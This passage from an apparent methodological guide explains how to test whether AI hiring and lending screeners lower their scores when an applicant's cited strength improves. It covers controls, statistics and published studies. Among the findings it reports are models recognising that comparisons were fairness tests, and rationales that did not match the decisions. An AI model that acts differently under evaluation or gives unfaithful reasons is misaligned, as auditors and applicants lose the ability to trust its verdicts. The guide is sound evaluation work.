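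The rewording control is still needed when the original application is run repeatedly. Yang and colleagues tested 24 combinations of edit, question and model. In 14 of them, the edit changed the answers more than rerunning the unchanged text did, but in 12 of those 14 its effect was not significantly different from that of rewording.

They also reanalysed a set of 70 high-stakes decision scenarios, the part of their work closest to hiring and lending. The two Llama models gave different answers when the person's race, gender or age changed, but none of the 14 differences was significantly larger than the effect of rewording.

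A control this demanding might also hide real effects, so they tested it with an edit that should change the answers. When they asked directly whether the patient was male, swapping the patient's gender changed 87% of the smaller model's answers, far more than rewording did.

Most of these figures count changes in both directions. A tester looking for changes in the wrong direction needs to count the falls in score separately for each edit, because rewording might raise as many scores as it lowers, while praise might lower nearly all of them.

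Yang and colleagues point out that rewording can also change the meaning slightly, which inflates the control's effect and makes a real penalty harder to see. For longer passages, the tester can use a fact check like the one in *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening*, which rejected rewritten résumés that dropped a required fact or added an unsupported skill.

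### A weakening edit of the same form

A tester can also weaken the strength, using the same kind of edit as the improvement. For example, the manager might say "an adequate analyst" instead of "an outstanding analyst". If any change to that sentence affects the screener's score, both edits should share that effect, but the stronger praise should raise the score and the weaker praise should lower it.

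Suppose the stronger version scores 71 and the weaker one 69, against 74 for the original. If the two changes in praise are equally large, simple arithmetic separates the effects:

$$\text{effect of praise} = \frac{71 - 69}{2} = +1 \qquad\qquad \text{shared effect} = \frac{71 + 69}{2} - 74 = -4$$

The stronger praise raised the score by one point, but editing the sentence at all lowered it by four. If the stronger version had scored 71 and the weaker one 77, the stronger praise would have lowered the score by three points and editing itself would have had no effect. That would be much better evidence that stronger praise moves the score the wrong way.

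The steps are rarely equal in practice. "Adequate" is faint praise, and a recruiter may take it as a warning. The weaker version also tests a different range of praise. A screener could prefer good references to adequate ones and still mark down outstanding ones, perhaps because they suggest the applicant will soon leave. A low score for the weaker version therefore doesn't prove that the stronger praise helped.

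The two versions should also be about the same length. Castleman and colleagues instructed the model that wrote their résumés to add or remove exactly the listed qualifications, keep the length within about 10% of the original, and keep the same number of jobs.

Without such limits, a model may write lopsided pairs. Arcuschin and colleagues had a model make résumés longer and shorter to test for a length preference. The longer versions grew by 4.9% on average, but the shorter ones shrank by 34.9% and lost achievements, skills and sometimes entire jobs. In one version of this test, another model judged that only 10% of the pairs changed length without changing something else that mattered.

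### A ladder in which only a number changes

When a strength is a number, the tester can try several values without changing anything else. For example, the analyst's grade average could go from 3.4 to 3.8 in steps of 0.1. Every version has the same length, wording and layout, so these can't explain a difference in the score.

A ladder also shows whether a fall is part of a trend. These are three possible results:

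| Grade average | 3.4 | 3.5 | 3.6 | 3.7 | 3.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady fall | 74 | 73 | 72 | 71 | 70 |
| Single dip | 74 | 75 | 76 | 71 | 77 |
| Rise, then level | 74 | 76 | 76 | 76 | 76 |

A tester who tried only grade averages of 3.4 and 3.7 would get scores of 74 and 71 in both of the first two rows. The steady fall suggests that the screener lowers the analyst's score for better grades. The single dip still breaks monotonicity if it recurs, but it looks more like an odd reaction to one version than a general penalty for good grades.

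Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, built ladders to study how models choose between outcomes, not applicants. Each ladder had seven versions of a statement, from least to most desirable, and the model compared every version with 30 other statements. A ladder passed a comparison only if the model never chose a higher version less often than the one below it, so a drop from 50% to 48% was enough to fail. They call this measure deliberately unforgiving. Longer ladders are more likely to fail by chance.

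They also checked the ladders before using them. A separate model had to rank the seven versions in the intended order and prefer the higher version in at least 95% of pairwise comparisons. The same model checked for steps that changed something other than the intended property. Of 146 ladders, 100 passed. Human reviewers had earlier asked for changes to 35 ladders, some because the steps used stronger adjectives without describing a real difference. A ladder of references running from "good" to "very good" to "excellent" would have the same problem.

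Loan applications suit this control well because many of their facts are numbers. Arcuschin and colleagues had a model rate their edits, and the model rated as clean every sampled pair that changed only income or the debt-to-income ratio. Their quality check rejected 20% of the types of edit they tried on loan applications, compared with 65% in hiring.

If a screener only accepts or rejects, each step of the ladder has to be measured by its acceptance rate. *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (2026) describes a similar check that plots a model's loan approval rate against the applicant's credit score, where the rate should rise with the score. Here, the borrower's income could go from $58,000 to $64,000 in steps of $2,000, with the percentage of income that goes to his debt payments adjusted to match.

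### Rewriting twice

If a language model writes the improved reference, it may also fix spelling, smooth the prose or add detail, and a rewording control may not reproduce all of these changes. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to cancel them out without identifying each one. The method rewrites the text to change one property, rewrites the result to change it back, and compares the two rewrites. Since the model wrote both, they should share the same kinds of unintended changes.

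They developed the method for *reward models*, which score answers and help to train language models. In one test, the property was whether a film review began with a vowel, which should not affect the score. A review full of spelling mistakes, beginning with "It", scored −7.6. GPT-4o rewrote it to begin with "Great" but also corrected the spelling without being asked, and the score rose to −5.6. When GPT-4o rewrote that version to begin with "It" again, the score stayed at −5.6. Comparing the original with the first rewrite wrongly suggests that the opening letter changed the score by two points, while comparing the two rewrites correctly shows no effect.

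Reber and colleagues repeated this over many reviews. In the reviews that began with a vowel, they misspelled more and more of the words. The estimate from a single rewrite moved further from zero as the mistakes increased, while the estimate from two rewrites stayed close to zero.

Here is how the method could work for the analyst's reference:

| Version of the reference | Warmth | Prose | Score |
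|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Original level | Manager's | 74 |
| First rewrite | Warmer | Rewriter's | 78 |
| Second rewrite | Back to the original level | Rewriter's | 80 |

The warmer reference scores four points higher than the original but two points lower than a reference in the same polished prose with the original warmth. The rewriter's style added six points, which hid the two-point drop from the added warmth. Comparing the two rewrites is therefore useful when the same model does the rewriting and the screening, since both rewrites should benefit from any preference the model has for its own prose.

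Reber and colleagues prove that the method gives the right average under two main assumptions. The rewriter's unintended changes must not depend on the direction of the rewrite, and their effect on the score must simply add to the effect of the intended change. The first assumption could easily fail with a reference letter. A model might add an impressive example to make the letter warmer, then leave the example in when toning the letter down.

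The second rewrite may also miss the original level. When Reber and colleagues had GPT-4o make a neutral question about folding clothes more positive and then more negative, the result described the clothes as "annoyingly the same size". A tester should have a reader compare the warmth of the second rewrite and the original without knowing which is which. The proof is about averages over many texts, so several pairs of rewrites are also better than one.

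### Choosing controls when queries are limited

The easiest way to save queries is to choose an edit that needs few controls, such as a change to a number. The best control depends on the form of the edit:

| Improving edit | Control to keep | Next one to add |
|---|---|---|
| Changing a number | Another value on the ladder | A change to an irrelevant number, such as the application's reference number |
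| Swapping a word | A rewording of the same size | A weakening swap |
| Adding a line or passage | Irrelevant text of the same length in the same place | A second irrelevant text on another subject |
| Rewriting with a language model | A rewrite of the rewrite | A second pair of rewrites |

Moving the sentence elsewhere in the application is a lower priority. It helps explain a fall, but the main comparison already controls for position if the irrelevant text is in the same place as the praise.

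The tester should divide most of the queries equally between the improved copy and its control, because the effect of the content is the difference between their scores. The original needs fewer repeats, but it must still be tested because a wrong-way change is a drop from the original verdict. With 30 queries, a reasonable split is 12 for the improved copy, 12 for the control and 6 for the original.

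When there are many applications to test, a tester who wants to know how often penalties occur should pick a smaller set at random and run the control on all of them. Running controls only on applications whose scores fell will miss every case in which longer text or better prose hid a penalty. It is enough for confirming apparent wrong-way changes, provided that the tester also sends the improved copies again, because some of the first falls will have been chance.

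## Querying the screener and counting wrong-way changes

The tester sends the original application, the improved copy and the control to the screener, then decides which differences in the replies count. The employer has usually already chosen the form of the reply, and that form limits what the test can detect.

### Verdicts, scores and comparisons

An accept-or-reject verdict reveals a change in an applicant's score only when the score is near the cut-off. Suppose the score varies from run to run with a standard deviation of 3 points, so about two-thirds of the scores fall within 3 points of the average. Suppose also that the cut-off is 70 and an edit lowers the average by 3 points.

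| Average score before and after | Accepted before | Accepted after |
|---|---|---|
| 85, then 82 | Almost always | Almost always |
| 74, then 71 | 91% | 63% |
| 60, then 57 | Almost never | Almost never |

The penalty is the same in every row, but a tester who saw only verdicts would detect it only for the applicant in the middle. Scores would show it for all three. In Roy and colleagues' comparison of six output formats, scores also generally reflected changes in qualifications better than yes-or-no verdicts did. If the screener returns only verdicts, the tester should pick applicants whom it accepts in most runs but not all.

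Scores can also miss small effects because models tend to give round numbers. *One Size Fits None* (2026) reports that when models without web search suggested how to divide an investment, 89% to 100% of their percentages were multiples of 5, although nobody had asked for round numbers. A screener that rounds this way might score the analyst 75 with or without a small penalty, but 70 with a slightly larger one.

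Scores can also cluster near the top of the scale. In *Judging What We Cannot Solve* (2026), two Qwen models that graded mathematics on a scale of 1 to 10 mostly gave scores near 10, while two GPT-OSS models used much more of the range. *AutoScreen-FW* (2026) found that more of GPT-5.1's résumé scores were in the high range than those of the models it was compared with.

A top score can't rise, so a tie there doesn't show that the strength had no effect on the screener. It can still fall by chance, and a tester who picks an applicant because she once scored 100 will often see a lower score next time, with or without an edit. Applicants with mid-range scores are more informative.

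Replacing an awkward scale with a finer one changes the screener. *Same Judgement, Different Scores* (2026) altered only the numerical scale on which models graded answers, then converted all the results to a common 100-point range. In 14.2% of cases, the new score differed from the one on a five-point scale by more than 10 points. The tester can run the finer scale as an extra check but should report those results separately.

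When a model compares applicants, the order in which they are listed can also affect the result. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, gave five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, job applications, loan applications and descriptions of emergency patients. When the models ranked four at a time, the first one listed gained 0.11 places on average. That was about twice the largest demographic effect they found on rankings, though the difference between the two effects could be due to chance. Putting each application in each position equally often balances out the order effect.

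Comparisons can also look more decisive than they are. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026), GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini judged pairs of good answers to 29 questions. The models usually picked a winner when they saw both answers together, even though the scores they gave the answers separately differed by an average of only 0.19 points out of 10 for one model and 0.36 for the other.

The analyst's original and improved copies differ only in a grade of 3.4 or 3.7. If the screener sees them side by side and is asked which is stronger, it can pick the higher number without revealing how it would treat either copy alone. It may also recognize that it is being tested. When Vohra and Ravikiran showed models four copies of one application that differed only in a name and an irrelevant detail, such as a hobby, the models always declared a tie. When asked an open question about the purpose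 of the request, they described it as a test of fairness or bias 89% of the time.

### How a third candidate can change the choice

The other people in a pool can affect a choice even when they have no chance of winning. Valkanova and Yordanov (2024), in *Irrelevant Alternatives Bias Large Language Model Hiring Decisions*, asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to choose between two candidates with opposite strengths, then added a third who was worse than one of them in both respects. This is one of their examples, for a nursing job in which both kinds of experience were equally important:

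| Candidate | Clinical decision-making | Patient care |
|---|---|---|
| Target | 3 years | 6 years |
| Competitor | 6 years | 3 years |
| Decoy | 2 years | 5 years |

The target dominates the decoy, but the competitor doesn't, because the decoy has more experience of patient care than the competitor. Nobody should hire the decoy, so adding it shouldn't make the target more attractive. Marketing researchers had already found that adding a decoy often has this effect on human shoppers, which they call the *attraction effect*.

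The researchers tried six jobs and every order of the candidates, and collected 100 answers from GPT-4 for each order. The decoy made GPT-3.5 more likely to choose the target in all six jobs and GPT-4 in five. The exception was mechanical engineer, but GPT-4 also chose the target more often for that job once the researchers gave the decoy the same degree. A prompt that explained the effect and warned against it didn't reliably reduce it.

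Both models are now old, and real applications contain far more than two facts, so the effect may be smaller in a current screener. The design still reveals a possible source of error in the test. If the analyst's original application stays in the pool when her improved copy is added, the copy dominates the original, which can then act as a decoy. The decoy might move the copy up and hide a penalty for better grades. Valkanova and Yordanov point out that an outdated CV left in an employer's database could have the same effect.

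If the screener judges applications one at a time, the tester should submit them one at a time. If it ranks a pool, the tester should replace the original with the improved copy and keep the other applicants and their order unchanged.

### A fresh session for every query

A model that has just given the analyst 74 may stay close to 74 when it scores her again. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) tested this by showing models a randomly chosen earlier score, which held no information about quality, before they graded an answer. The researchers concluded that such scores make the next judgement less independent.

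Earlier material in a prompt can affect a model's answer even if it contains no score. In *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov, 2026), models chose between a standard and a more expensive version of a product. Earlier questions in the same prompt that presented shopping as a treat or as a routine purchase shifted the models' choices in a later question that did neither. The tester should therefore run each query in a new session with no memory of previous ones, unless the employer's system processes several applicants in one conversation. In that case, the tester should reproduce the whole conversation and change only the analyst's file.

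The prompt has to stay the same too. When Yagubyan reworded the instructions without changing their meaning, the majority verdict changed in 25% of the cases tested.

If a tester sends the original application before a model update and the improved copy after it, the update can look like the effect of the edit. *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) used 12 models to score student essays and compared five pairs of older and newer models, each pair from the same company. The average score shifted in every pair, by up to 133 points on a 1,000-point scale. One model became unavailable partway through the study.

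Alternating between the original, the improved copy and the control spreads any such shift across all three. Scoring a fixed set of other applications at intervals also helps. In Sunkavalli's data, 20 essays were enough to detect four of the five shifts.

### Why the same query gets different answers

A language model calculates a probability for each possible next word or piece of a word, then usually draws one at random. The *temperature* setting controls how often it draws the less likely ones. At a temperature of zero, it should always take the most likely one, so the same request should get the same answer. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* explains that commercial services still don't guarantee identical answers.

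The cause is rounding. A computer working to limited precision gets 0 from (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ but 0.1 from 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰), although the two sums are mathematically equal. A busy server processes several people's requests together, and the size of the group can change the order in which it adds numbers. The resulting differences are tiny, but they can change which of two almost equally likely words the model picks, and the rest of the answer depends on that word.

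Suzuki (2026), in *Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models*, measured how much this matters in a task similar to screening. Models read documents about a medical device and labelled a requirement "Satisfied", "Not satisfied" or "Cannot determine". Suzuki sent 70 requests to seven models, each through two commercial services, five times a day on two days. In 12 of the 14 combinations of model and service, the label changed for at least one request. These are some of the results from the first day:

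| Model and service | Requests whose label changed, out of 70 | Chance that two runs differ |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, Gemini API | 0 | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude API | 4 | 3.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI API | 6 | 4.6% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, Claude API | 11 | 8.1% |
| GPT-6 Luna, Azure | 18 | 13.7% |

Only Claude Haiku 4.5 ran at a temperature of zero, and its labels still varied. The services for the other Claude models and the OpenAI models rejected the setting, and according to Google's documentation, the setting has no effect on its models. So a tester often can't turn off the variation, and shouldn't turn it off if the employer hasn't done so.

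Gemini 3.8 Flash gave each request the same label in all five runs on a given day, but its label for one or two requests differed between the days. Running the test on two days guards against overestimating the model's stability. Checking that the service isn't returning a stored copy of its first answer also helps, since *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) warns that stored copies can make a model look more stable than it is.

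Claude Opus 5.5's stated reasons varied more than its labels. It changed the label for 11 requests and the passages it cited as evidence for 23. The rationale for the analyst's application may likewise cite her grades in some runs and omit them in others. The tester should record how often the rationales for the original application mention the strength, because a reason given in only 3 of 20 runs is a weak claim to test.

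Verdicts vary most from run to run for applicants near the cut-off. Gao and Jiang (2026), in *When Hiring Becomes Agent-Mediated*, ran 191 borderline résumés through GPT-5.5 three times. With a pass mark of 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 1, only two résumés got mixed verdicts. When the researchers applied a pass mark of 0.59 to the same scores, 15 did, because more scores lay close to it. With Claude Opus 4.7, a similar change raised the number from 5 to 14.

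*Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found the same pattern in the models' word probabilities. Rounding hardly affected probabilities close to 0 or 1, but significantly affected those between 0.2 and 0.8.

Re-runs of the unchanged application show how many falls to expect without any edit. If the screener accepts an applicant with probability *a*, the chance that it accepts her once and rejects her the next time is:

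$$a(1-a)$$

If an improvement doesn't change how often the screener accepts an applicant, the chance that it accepts the original application and then rejects the improved one is 1% for someone it accepts in 99% of runs, 9% at 90% and 25% at 50%. One acceptance followed by one rejection is therefore poor evidence of a wrong-way change. Fluri and colleagues note that one counterexample proves a deterministic model inconsistent, whereas a randomised model can break a rule by chance.

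Yagubyan estimated how many times a question must be repeated to find a model's usual verdict. On average, 11 runs were enough for the majority verdict to match that of 50 runs with 95% probability, though the least stable questions needed 15. Detecting whether an edit has changed how often the model accepts an applicant can take more runs.

### Testing one applicant

Suppose the analyst's screener returns only "shortlist" or "reject", and the tester sends each version 20 times.

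| | Shortlisted | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 18 | 2 |
| Improved copy | 9 | 11 |

*Fisher's exact test* calculates how easily chance could produce such a gap. The 40 runs include 27 shortlistings and 13 rejections. If the edit made no difference, every way of dealing these results into two groups of 20 would be equally likely. The test finds the share of these ways that leave the original with two rejections or fewer:

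$$p = \frac{\binom{13}{0}\binom{27}{20} + \binom{13}{1}\binom{27}{19} + \binom{13}{2}\binom{27}{18}}{\binom{40}{20}} \approx 0.003$$

Chance would produce a fall at least this large about 3 times in 1,000. The test is *one-sided*, meaning it counts only falls, which is fair because the tester wrote down the expected direction beforehand. If the analyst was the only applicant tested, the tester can conclude that the screener shortlists the improved copy less often, because 0.003 is far below the usual threshold of 0.05. The tester can then run the same test on the improved copy and its control to see whether the side effects of editing could explain the fall.

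The tester has to fix the number of runs in advance. Someone who checks the result after every run and stops as soon as *p* drops below 0.05 will have a false alarm rate far above 5%.

If the screener returns scores, the tester can compare averages. With *n* runs of each version and a standard deviation of *s*, the uncertainty in the difference, known as its standard error, is:

$$SE = s\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}}$$

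With *s* = 3 and 20 runs each, the standard error is 0.95 points. A fall from 74 to 71 is more than three standard errors, so it would rarely happen by chance. With 1,000 runs each, the standard error is 0.13, so even a fall of 0.3 points would be statistically significant.

A fall that small hardly matters to the analyst, so the tester should also decide beforehand on the smallest fall worth reporting. That might be 2 points, or whatever fall raises her chance of rejection by 5 percentage points.

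### Testing 200 applicants

The same result is much weaker evidence if the tester picked the analyst out of 200 applicants because hers was the biggest fall. Even if the edits affected nobody, the chance that at least one of the 200 would have a *p* as low as hers could be as high as 44%.

The simplest remedy, the *Bonferroni correction*, divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. Here the corrected threshold is 0.05 / 200 = 0.00025, and the analyst's p-value of 0.003 is more than ten times too large. If the original is shortlisted 18 times, the improved copy would have to be shortlisted 6 times or fewer for the difference to count as significant.

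A result that misses the corrected threshold doesn't rule out a wrong-way change. Suppose the screener's true shortlisting rates are 90% for the original and 45% for the improved copy. With 20 runs of each, the test would detect the fall about 90% of the time at the ordinary threshold but only about 25% of the time at the corrected one. Doubling the runs helps a lot. At the same rates, the expected counts would be 36 out of 40 and 18 out of 40, which give a *p* of about 0.000015.

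Sending every application 80 times may cost too much, so the tester can first do a few runs on all 200 applicants to find the ten with the largest falls, then test those ten with entirely new runs. The new runs are essential because the first ones were used to choose the ten. The corrected threshold is then 0.05 / 10 = 0.005, and a repeat result of 18 against 9 would pass.

The *Benjamini–Hochberg procedure* is less strict. It limits the expected share of false alarms among the flagged cases instead of the chance of any false alarm. The tester sorts the results by *p*, finds the largest *k* for which the *k*th smallest *p* is at most 0.05 × *k* / 200, and flags the first *k* results. If twelve applicants had results like the analyst's, the limit for the twelfth would be 0.003 and the tester would flag all twelve.

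Vohra and Ravikiran used this procedure on 36 planned comparisons between demographic groups, and none remained significant. One comparison of job application ratings would have just passed the usual threshold if it had been the only one.

### What a good average can hide

Suppose each of 200 loan applicants gets one decision before an improving edit and one after. The screener newly accepts 31 of them, newly rejects 9 and makes the same decision as before on the other 160. Acceptances rise by 22, or 11 percentage points, and a standard test of whether the gains outnumber the losses gives a *p* below 0.001. On average, then, the screener rewards the strength.

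It also hides nine applicants whom the screener accepted at first but rejected after one strength in their applications improved. The screener's rationales for these nine may have cited that strength, and the other 31 applicants' gains don't make those rationales accurate.

Some of the nine wrong-way changes may be due to chance. If sending the 200 unchanged applications again produces four new rejections, about five of the nine remain unexplained. But chance could produce a gap of nine to four about 13% of the time, and the comparison doesn't show which five applicants the edit affected. To find that out, the tester needs to run both versions of each of the nine applications repeatedly.

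Who gets through can change even more while the total stays the same. Gao and Jiang compared a screener that called the model once with one in which two AI agents, representing the employer and the candidate, discussed the application first. They set the pass mark so that each method passed borderline résumés 150 times in total across three runs with GPT-5.5. The single-call method passed 43 résumés in all three runs and the discussion method passed 36, but only 24 résumés were in both groups.

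### What a clean result allows

If none of 200 applicants shows a wrong-way change, the true rate could still be above zero. The largest rate that would give a clean result at least 5% of the time comes from solving:

$$(1-r)^{200} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad r \approx 1.5\%$$

The limit is approximately 3 divided by the number of applicants. At a rate of 1.5%, 150 of 10,000 applicants would do worse after an improvement. Suzuki gives the same kind of limit for the model and service combinations whose labels never changed within a day. With no changes in 70 requests, the rate of change could still be as high as 4.2%. For a single applicant accepted in all five runs, the rejection rate could still be as high as 45%.

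These limits assume that the cases are independent. Applicants for the same job share an advert, a prompt and often a similar background, so a quirk in how the screener reads one advert can affect them all. If there are *m* applicants per job and *ρ* measures how alike their results are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical, a standard adjustment gives the effective sample size:

$$n_{\text{effective}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

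With 200 applicants spread over 10 jobs and *ρ* = 0.1, the effective number of applicants is 69, so finding no wrong-way changes is still consistent with a true rate of up to about 4%. If all applicants for the same job had the same result, the effective number would be 10, and the limit would be 26%.

Many variants of a few applications give limited evidence about other applications. Vohra and Ravikiran's 480 job applications were 12 profiles under 40 pairs of names, and they caution that conclusions about other profiles rest on those 12. Adding jobs usually improves a test more than adding applicants to the same jobs.

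A clean result also rules out only falls large enough for the test to detect. The tester can set the smallest meaningful fall in advance and check whether the data exclude a fall that large. Vohra and Ravikiran used this approach to test for a rating advantage for applicants with Black names, which an earlier study had put at 0.090 points on a five-point scale. Their data limited the advantage to at most 0.084 points, which ruled out one as large as the earlier estimate.

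### Reading the answers automatically

With thousands of replies, a program has to extract the verdicts, and its mistakes can look like changes in the screener's behaviour. A program that searches for "shortlisted" will find it in "should not be shortlisted". One that takes the first number in the reply may record the analyst's grade average as her score. In 17.1% of the replies that could be checked, Rastogi's first program returned the option that the model had rejected. Using it would have produced six significant results instead of four.

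Programs that use fixed text patterns to find a model's answer fail at very different rates depending on the model and task. *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026) measured these failures on multiple-choice questions. For the 3-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, the program failed on 5.2% of replies in an easy science test and 47.4% in a harder, more general one. For Gemma 3 27B, it failed on at most 3.6% of replies in any of the six tests.

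Errors are most harmful when they affect one version of the application more than the other. For example, the program may miss more verdicts if the improved copy leads the model to write a longer discussion before its verdict. Leaving out the unreadable replies can then leave different applicants in the before and after groups. A similar imbalance misled Vohra and Ravikiran at first. In part of their data, Black names seemed to score 0.32 points lower under reworded instructions, but those names had appeared on weaker applications. When they compared the same applications, the gap was 0.01.

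A fixed reply format prevents many of these errors, as long as the employer's prompt already asks for one. The tester should keep every reply in full and have someone read a random sample from each version without knowing which version each reply came from. Rechecking only the apparent wrong-way changes would remove false falls but leave any real falls that the program had missed.

Unreadable replies need their own category. Suppose 3 of the improved copy's 11 "rejections" are actually replies that ended before giving a verdict. Counting all three as shortlistings, the assumption most favourable to the screener, gives 18 shortlistings out of 20 for the original copy and 12 out of 20 for the improved one. The analyst's *p* rises from 0.003 to 0.03, which would still pass if she were the only applicant tested, but by a much smaller margin.

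## How often language models have moved the wrong way

Nobody seems to have published a count of how often a model's assessment of a job or loan application gets worse when a strength it cited is improved. In nearly all studies, the researchers chose which qualification to add or remove, regardless of the reasons the model gave. Their results measure monotonicity but don't directly measure faithfulness. If a model marks an applicant down for an extra qualification that it never mentioned, its judgement is flawed, but its rationale may still be accurate.

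Models could move the wrong way more or less often for cited strengths than they did in these studies. Citing a strength is some evidence that the model gives it weight, which should make a fall less likely when that strength is improved. But rationales mostly cite strengths that already meet the requirement, and improving those further can help as little as extra experience did in Hoffmann and colleagues' study, which makes a fall by chance more likely.

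### Fixing a weakness the model named

Two studies from September 2026 come closer to testing stated reasons because their edits are based on the model's own statements, though both start from a weakness instead of a strength. In Rastogi's experiment, one of the two, an edit supplied a fact that the model had identified as missing. In a pilot, the models' answers mentioned such a gap unprompted in only 20.8% of questions, but in 72.5% when the prompt asked what they had ruled out and why. Their accuracy hardly changed. Many of the reasons therefore appeared only on request, so a tester who adds such a request to an employer's prompt may test reasons that the screener would never have given otherwise.

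The other study, *Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* (2026), tested systems that match patients to clinical trials. When a system judged a patient ineligible, it listed the conditions that ruled the patient out. The researchers edited the patient's record so that those conditions no longer held, used a second model to discard faulty edits, and ran the system again. GPT-4.1 changed its verdict in 65.0% of cases and GPT-5 in 59.5%. A matching system called LLMMatch did so in 48.9%, or 57.7% when prompted to list every change that would make the patient eligible.

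Even GPT-4.1, the best of these systems, still rejected about a third of the patients after its stated objections were removed. Faulty edits explain part of this, because a clinician who checked a sample of the edits found only about 80% valid. If none of the faulty edits changed a verdict, GPT-4.1 would have changed its verdict after about 81% (65 / 80) of the valid ones, and still rejected nearly one in five of those patients.

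The experiment could not have found wrong-way changes, because a patient already judged ineligible can't get a worse verdict. The unchanged verdicts suggest that the stated reasons were incomplete or had little to do with the decision.

### Picking the weaker of two résumés

The largest set of relevant comparisons comes from Castleman and colleagues. They collected 186 job adverts in 25 categories from the recruitment site Greenhouse and used language models to list each advert's required and preferred qualifications. The models then wrote a base résumé with exactly the required qualifications. They made stronger résumés by adding one, two or three random preferred qualifications, and weaker ones by removing one, two or three required qualifications. The résumés in a pair are therefore *nested*, meaning the stronger one has every relevant qualification of the weaker one and at least one more.

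Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 each wrote résumés, in case models favoured their own writing. The two applicants in each pair had different names, but in the main test the names suggested the same race and sex. The researchers read a sample of 80 pairs, removed four with errors, and dropped pairs of differently qualified applicants whose résumés differed by fewer than 120 characters. That left 1,202 pairs in the main test.

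Nine models then saw both résumés, in random order, and could pick one or decline to choose. This table averages the results for the résumés by Gemini and Claude:

| Model | Picked the stronger: one qualification apart | Two apart | Three apart | Share of errors that were wrong picks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 90.0% | 98.0% | 99.0% | 7% |
| GPT-5 | 86.5% | 95.5% | 98.5% | 10% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85.0% | 95.0% | 98.0% | 6% |
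| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 78.5% | 93.0% | 97.0% | 16% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 78.0% | 95.0% | 97.5% | 12% |
| DeepSeek 3.1 | 69.5% | 88.5% | 93.0% | 6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 65.5% | 75.5% | 77.0% | 65% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 54.5% | 82.0% | 91.5% | 7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 47.0% | 71.5% | 82.0% | 6% |

A model makes an error when it picks the weaker applicant or declines to choose, but only picking the weaker applicant goes the wrong way. For eight of the nine models, at least 84% of the errors were refusals to choose. For the ninth, Llama 3.1 8B, 65% of the errors were picks for the weaker applicant.

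Castleman and colleagues don't give the rate of wrong picks for each number of qualifications, but multiplying the error rate by the share of wrong picks gives an estimate. With one qualification's difference, the calculation for GPT-5 and Llama 3.1 8B is:

$$\text{GPT-5: } (1-0.865)\times 0.10 \approx 1\% \qquad\qquad \text{Llama 3.1 8B: } (1-0.655)\times 0.65 \approx 22\%$$

The same calculation gives between 1% and 3% for each of the other seven models. When the difference is three qualifications, it gives 15% for Llama 3.1 8B and about 1% or less for the rest.

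These rates are calculated from pooled shares, not measured directly. The share of wrong picks covers all the pairs, and it may be higher or lower when the applicants differ by only one qualification. For GPT-5 the possible error is small. Even if all its wrong picks came from applicants one qualification apart, the rate would be only about 2%, assuming equally many pairs at each level.

#### Penalty or guesswork

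A model that picks the less qualified applicant may be guessing rather than holding the extra qualification against the other applicant. Castleman and colleagues also tested pairs with equal qualifications, where the right answer is to decline to choose. For software engineering jobs, Llama 3.1 8B declined in only 18% of these pairs and picked someone in the other 82%. If it had no preference, each applicant would win about 41% of the time.

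When one applicant in a software engineering pair was better qualified, Llama 3.1 8B picked the weaker one about 14% of the time, down from about 41% without the extra qualifications. That is a large change in the right direction. Most of the model's wrong picks look like guesswork rather than a penalty for being better qualified.

Llama 3.1 8B's rate of wrong picks in software engineering also depended on the wording of the prompt. It was 14% with the original prompt, 23% with a version reworded by a person, and 29% with a version reworded by a language model. None of the other eight models exceeded 2% with any of the three prompts. Rewording could still make them decline to choose more often. Gemma 3 12B declined in 4% of pairs with the original prompt and 31% with the version reworded by a person.

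Many employers need a decision and won't let a screener decline to choose. If each model settled its declined pairs by coin toss, GPT-5's wrong picks on pairs that differ by one qualification would rise from about 1% to 7%. Those of Llama 3.3 70B would rise from 3% to 28%, the same rate as for Llama 3.1 8B. Models forced to choose would probably do better than a coin toss, but most models' low error rates depend on letting them decline.

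#### Real résumés and different kinds of qualification

Invented résumés are tidier than real ones, so Castleman and colleagues repeated the test by adding or removing qualifications in anonymised résumés that people had posted on Reddit. For software engineers, the models picked the stronger applicant 9 percentage points less often on average than with invented résumés, almost entirely because they declined to choose more often. Llama 3.1 8B picked the weaker applicant in about 13% of pairs, and no other model did so in more than about 1%. The test used only ten real résumés per occupation.

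Models picked the stronger applicant in 85% of decisions where the résumés differed in education and 81% where they differed in a soft skill, such as curiosity. They did so in about 66% of decisions when the added qualification appeared only in the opening summary, compared with 83% when it appeared in the body of the résumé. Some of the refusals to choose may have been reasonable. For a job that required a technical degree or equivalent practical experience, seven of eight models declined to choose between an applicant whose résumé listed a computer science degree from Harvard and one whose résumé listed no education. The researchers counted this as an error, but a recruiter might also have treated the two as equal, because experience could replace the degree.

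The pairs also differ from an improving edit because half of the design removes a requirement instead of adding a strength, and because the models see the two applicants side by side. An employer's screener would usually see only one version of the analyst's application, so it would have no second copy showing that a qualification had been added.

### Adding and removing qualifications in a single résumé

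Roy and colleagues built on this design but also had models judge each résumé by itself, which is closer to the analyst's case. Their 14 jobs came from the Indian labour market and ranged from backend engineer to orthopaedic surgeon. For each job, they started with a résumé that had only the required qualifications. They then chose three required qualifications to remove and three preferred ones to add, and tried every combination within each group. This produced 15 résumés for each job (the original, seven weaker versions and seven stronger ones) and 210 in total.

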